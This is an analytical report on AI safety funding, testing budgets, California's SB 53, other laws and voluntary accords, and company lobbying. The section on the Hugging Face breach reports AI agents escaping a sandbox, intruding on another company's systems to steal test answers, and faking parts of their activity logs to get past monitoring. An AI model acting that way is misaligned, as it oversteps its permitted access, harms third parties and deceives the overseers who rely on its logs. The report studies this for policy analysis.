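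A grant's label doesn't show what the grant achieved. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million to reduce risk, partly by gaining a seat on its board. OpenAI later became a leading developer of the systems that the foundation worries about. The 2017 total for safety spending is much larger if it includes this grant than if it includes only research on making AI safer. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so his financial interests and his philanthropy aren't entirely separate.

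The 2023 total is more than four times what Congress sets aside each year for the American testing center. Private donors can therefore make a real difference to a small field, but they can't require a company to let anyone test its model. The field also depends on only a few of them. If a foundation that supplied half of a research group's income changed its priorities, the group might have to lay off half its staff, even if the danger hadn't changed. The OpenAI Foundation's grants could reduce that dependence.

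### How much a testing body needs

Governments don't train frontier models, so they may need much smaller budgets than companies do. A good test can be used on many models, and the British institute gives its testing software, Inspect, to others. Reading a company's safety report and asking for missing evidence takes experts but few chips, and writing a technical standard takes even fewer chips. On this view, £60 million a year is a reasonable budget for a body that checks other people's work, and its being a small share of public research spending doesn't mean that safety is neglected.

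Others reply that testers need enough staff and compute to find what the companies have missed. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1 percent of attempts. A tester who runs 50 attempts has about a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one success, and one who runs 500 has a 99 percent chance. Each attempt costs more when the task is long, and models now work on some tasks for hours. An institute with too little compute could sincerely report that a model was safe because it had never seen it succeed at the dangerous task.

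Governments have far less to spend on AI safety than the leading companies. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, £60 million is about $80 million, or 9 percent of the low estimate of $0.9 billion for Anthropic's safety compute in 2026. Salaries are also a problem. At $370,000 each, the middle of the range OpenAI advertised for a specialist in biological and chemical risks, the American center's $10 million would pay for 27 people, with nothing left for computers. Some specialists accept less to work in government, but a testing body that relies on this will find it harder to replace those who leave.

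Companies could provide the compute that testers need. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, more than three times the AI Security Institute's planned budget for the year. The credits save public money and create no obvious conflict of interest, because the lab's main job is to detect biological threats. The same arrangement would be riskier for a body that tests the donors' own models, because a company unhappy with the results could stop the credits.

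The right budget depends on what a government wants to do. Setting standards and reviewing companies' evidence is fairly cheap. Finding rare failures independently costs much more, and the cost will probably rise as models take on longer tasks. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, told The Star that "the relative speed of the technology" compared with governments keeps her up at night.

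The American center looks underfunded for either job. The administration, the committee's chairman and the bill's sponsor all proposed at least doubling its funding. The British case is less clear, because the institute has tested dozens of models on its current budget, and its most visible failure in 2026 was not getting access to one model.

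## Whether laws, deadlines and outside checks improve follow-through

Some promises that AI companies used to make voluntarily are now legal duties. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the European Union regulates the most capable general-purpose models. The White House has kept its agreements voluntary, but it recently added deadlines to one of them. If penalties and deadlines improve follow-through, companies should behave differently once they face them.

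### Duties and penalties

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), such a company must:

- publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year;
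- publish summaries of its risk assessments no later than the release of a new model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

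Requiring a company to follow its own framework makes the priorities in it legally enforceable. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework risked mainly criticism. Now California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. But a company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

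New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended law requires safety frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet.

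The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet these duties, which includes writing a safety framework. The European Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026.

The table shows each maximum penalty for a hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue that spends $1 billion on compute to train a model. It includes SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

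| Rule | Maximum penalty | For the hypothetical company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of compute cost for a first violation | $100 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | $1 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion |
| White House accord and Paris Call | None | Nothing |

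The company would earn back California's maximum fine for one violation in less than 11 minutes. A fine that small is unlikely to change a budget by itself, but a company could also lose customers or investors if a court found that it had broken its own safety promises.

### Frameworks and safety reports

The best evidence that companies responded to the law is that five of the companies in the Future of Life Institute's index published or updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. That timing suggests the deadlines had some effect, but California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, and that the problem was inconsistent and insufficient reporting.

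SB 53 requires a company to describe how it sets the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, but it doesn't require the thresholds to be numerical. A company can therefore comply with an undemanding framework that leaves it wide discretion.

A stronger test is whether companies without a framework published one. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai still had none when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. All four are based outside the United States, and some may have too little revenue or use too little compute for SB 53 to require one. The institute ranked Mistral, which is French, last even though the EU leads in AI regulation. However, the evidence predates the European Commission's power to issue fines, and a company could satisfy European officials with an unpublished framework.

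Four of the companies that expanded their frameworks had also weakened their pause commitments. Legal enforcement may encourage this. Promises are riskier to make once a prosecutor can enforce them, so a company might drop the ones it isn't sure of meeting. But SB 53 can't explain every case. In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the law, OpenAI gave itself room to relax its requirements in response to a rival.

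SB 53 could have a clearer effect on late safety reports. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a short document on the model's abilities and safety, about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental. The law now requires a report before or at release, but it exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. If regulators applied that exemption to public releases labeled "experimental", companies could still publish late.

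Seven months after SB 53 took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing on August 10 that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" (Mission Local).

### The Hugging Face breach

Incident reporting had its first major test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. About 700 AI agents took part in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). But Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report.

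SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: theft of model weights that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The agents hurt nobody when they tried to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore describes the exclusion too broadly when it says that it covers OpenAI's evaluation. The research group METR later reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity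 logs. Snow spoke before that report came out, so a lawyer could argue that the fourth definition applied. The state agency has not taken that view. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. The bill would also have required annual outside audits, but an audit might have taken place months before the agents escaped, and the auditor would have had to choose the right environment to examine.

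OpenAI allowed outside checks on its own terms. It let METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigate the period from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public learned a lot from their work about what the agents did, but much less about whether managers had acted on warnings, which matters more for judging OpenAI's priorities.

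The arrangement also shows how much voluntary audits depend on a company's cooperation. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed had allegedly shared confidential information with independent evaluators, and that one had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell an auditor.

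### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16. According to Xinhua, he alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and is asking the court to end a public nuisance. Both grounds are much older than SB 53 and don't depend on its definition of an incident.

OpenAI seems to have told investigators more than it had told the public. According to the complaint, the company acknowledged to them more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. These figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and the two sides may disagree about what counts as losing control. Still, they are the most direct evidence available that investigators with legal powers can uncover safety failures a company has not made public.

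In the suit, Bonta also argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, given how its models behaved (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling the company out for a challenge that every major AI developer had identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

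The court has not yet ruled, but if Bonta wins, an order to change OpenAI's testing would probably matter more than the civil penalties. The state wants OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation each to pay $2,500 per violation, which would total only $400,000 if 80 incidents counted as one violation each. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants any profits from the alleged conduct.

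### Disclosure and investment

SB 53's duties to publish frameworks and report risks set no minimum for money, staff or compute. A company that cut safety research from 6 to 3 percent of its research compute could still comply, as long as it kept the promises in its framework. Some money would go into compliance, but writing reports for regulators doesn't necessarily make a model safer.

The law's supporters had a different aim. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy while companies design their own safety measures. The study, published by the Carnegie Endowment, recommends strengthening outside assessment and making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Its contributors' later jobs also show how small this field is. One has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state agency that receives the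 companies' reports, and an adviser to the study has joined OpenAI.

OpenAI increased its safety investment in August by adding monitoring (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*), a month after the breach and before Bonta announced his investigation. The breach is therefore a more likely cause than the lawsuit, although OpenAI may have expected legal trouble.

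SB 27, which California state senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, would regulate investment directly. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide compute among risk mitigation, research and development, and customers, and independent reviewers would verify the reports. The bill would also let the Office of Emergency Services require a minimum share of compute for risk mitigation.

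Such a rule would give outsiders the figure they most lack. For it to work, the state would need to count monitoring separately from safety research and set a minimum larger than the likely error in an audit.

A companion bill, AB 1, would have state-assigned evaluators independently oversee large developers and let the state suspend a model's training, use or release. Both bills are only proposals. A draft federal law would block state laws on AI model development for three years, which could prevent parts of either bill from taking effect.

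### Deadlines without penalties

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Like the company commitments of 2023, it initially had no dates. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the companies would have to make their promises more specific.

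They did so on December 3, when the White House announced deadlines after a meeting with all six. The first two columns below are based on *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The third lists the minimum that would seem to satisfy each promise as worded.

| Deadline | Promise | Least a company could do |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Assign the job to existing staff |
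| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | Publish a plan |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Adopt standards it wrote itself |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Try to arrange a meeting |

The dates make the accord much easier to check than the 2023 commitments. By January 1, journalists can ask each company to name its auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that misses a date faces no penalty. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim" to hold the board review, so a company that never holds one could still claim to have kept its word.

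None of the deadlines has passed, so nobody knows yet whether the signatories will meet them. Announcing a safety team would show little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have them. A well-staffed team would be a real change at SpaceX's xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found no meaningful safety team. The most informative result would be an auditor's report that criticised the company paying for it.

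The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, has no deadlines. The Next Web reported that signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. A company that had done no outside testing a year later could say that it had not yet been appropriate. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord, while Google and Meta signed only the accord. Signing both is weak evidence that a company gives safety a higher priority, since the Paris Call commits it to little more than the accord does.

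### Lobbying and election spending

A company can also show its priorities by supporting or opposing laws that would bind it. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but, according to Mission Local, called for a stronger SB 53 after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI's change of position may be sincere, but opposing regulation had become harder by then because people were discussing a breach that its own models had caused.

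Opponents had already weakened SB 53 before it became law. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes this to lobbying by the technology industry. An official analysis for the California Assembly lists changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns:

- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

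According to another analysis from the California Legislature, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm, and made companies' assessments of internal use confidential. The Hugging Face breach later did not have to be reported under the law, partly because of the narrower definition of an incident.

The six companies in the White House accord have now promised to hire auditors more than three years before the original SB 53 would have required audits. The events of the summer may have changed minds in the industry. Companies may also find an audit more acceptable when they choose the auditor and a bad result carries no legal penalty. The signatories weren't necessarily the companies that fought the audit clause.

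Election spending shows more clearly who wants which rules. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. It began in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and aimed to discourage AI regulation. By mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. It spent $8.2 million of that opposing Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, and Bores lost the race.

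Groups that favour AI regulation were also spending heavily by then. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener's campaign for Congress. Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. These figures are not final totals for either side.

Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from OpenAI staff, which shows that employees can influence what executives do with their money. The backlash is also stronger evidence of disagreement inside the company than a survey answer, because it demanded more of employees. But Brockman's donations were personal, so they don't show how OpenAI as a company ranks safety.

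Donations are better evidence of which laws people prefer than of how much they care about safety. Public First's $3 million is about 0.3 percent of the low estimate of Anthropic's annual spending on safety compute. People can also oppose a particular state law and still be concerned about AI. Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that federal regulation would be better.

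### Amodei's proposals and regulatory capture

Dario Amodei set out possible federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. Frontier companies would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators working inside the company. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under this legislation a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

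These rules would bind both Anthropic and its competitors, which is what a worried company would ask for, according to the race models. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. His objection has some merit because compliance often has a fixed cost. If evaluations cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 percent of it, and one with $500 million would spend 4 percent.

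A rule can avoid much of this problem by exempting smaller companies, as SB 53 does. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *RTFB* that the meaningful restrictions in California's two new bills would apply only to frontier companies, putting OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. A compulsory 60-day wait would also be hardest on companies with the strongest models. Amodei's plan could still help Anthropic if it slowed rivals that were catching up, or if Anthropic had already paid for safeguards that others lacked.

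The new California bills test companies' priorities better than general proposals do, because they contain specific duties that companies can support or oppose. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already publicly backed one or both bills. Mowshowitz quotes Neel Nanda, a DeepMind researcher, as hoping that Google will support them. If a company endorses a binding minimum for risk mitigation and keeps supporting it as legislators write the details, that will be much stronger evidence that it prioritizes safety than endorsing regulation in principle.

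### Several causes at once

Comparing companies before and after a law can't isolate its effect when so much else changed in the same year:

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | SB 53 takes effect |
| July | OpenAI's models breach Hugging Face; AI companies' employees publish their letter |
| August | The EU gains the power to fine developers; OpenAI pauses some training and adds monitoring |
| September | California opens its investigation; the companies sign the White House accord |
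| November | California sues OpenAI |
| December | The six companies agree to dates for the accord |

Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents after the Hugging Face breach, even though SB 53 didn't cover those incidents. They may have wanted to get ahead of journalists, reassure customers or avoid stricter laws. In an update on September 30, the day California served its subpoena, OpenAI notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models. The company had probably prepared the notices earlier, but the state had already announced its investigation, so it's impossible to tell from the timing which pressure mattered.

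Models were also becoming more capable, which gave companies reasons to spend more on safety regardless of what the law required. A company whose agents can break into other companies' systems needs more monitoring than one whose model can only write text. Safety spending could therefore have risen because the risks grew, even if companies gave safety no higher priority than before.

Researchers could use SB 53's revenue threshold to separate these causes by comparing developers with slightly more than $500 million in revenue to similar developers just below it. Both groups read the same news and face similar technical risks. However, few companies train models large enough for this to work well, and those below the threshold may comply early because they expect to grow. Researchers would learn more from monthly compute figures like those SB 27 would require, especially if companies had to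 start publishing them several months before any minimum took effect.
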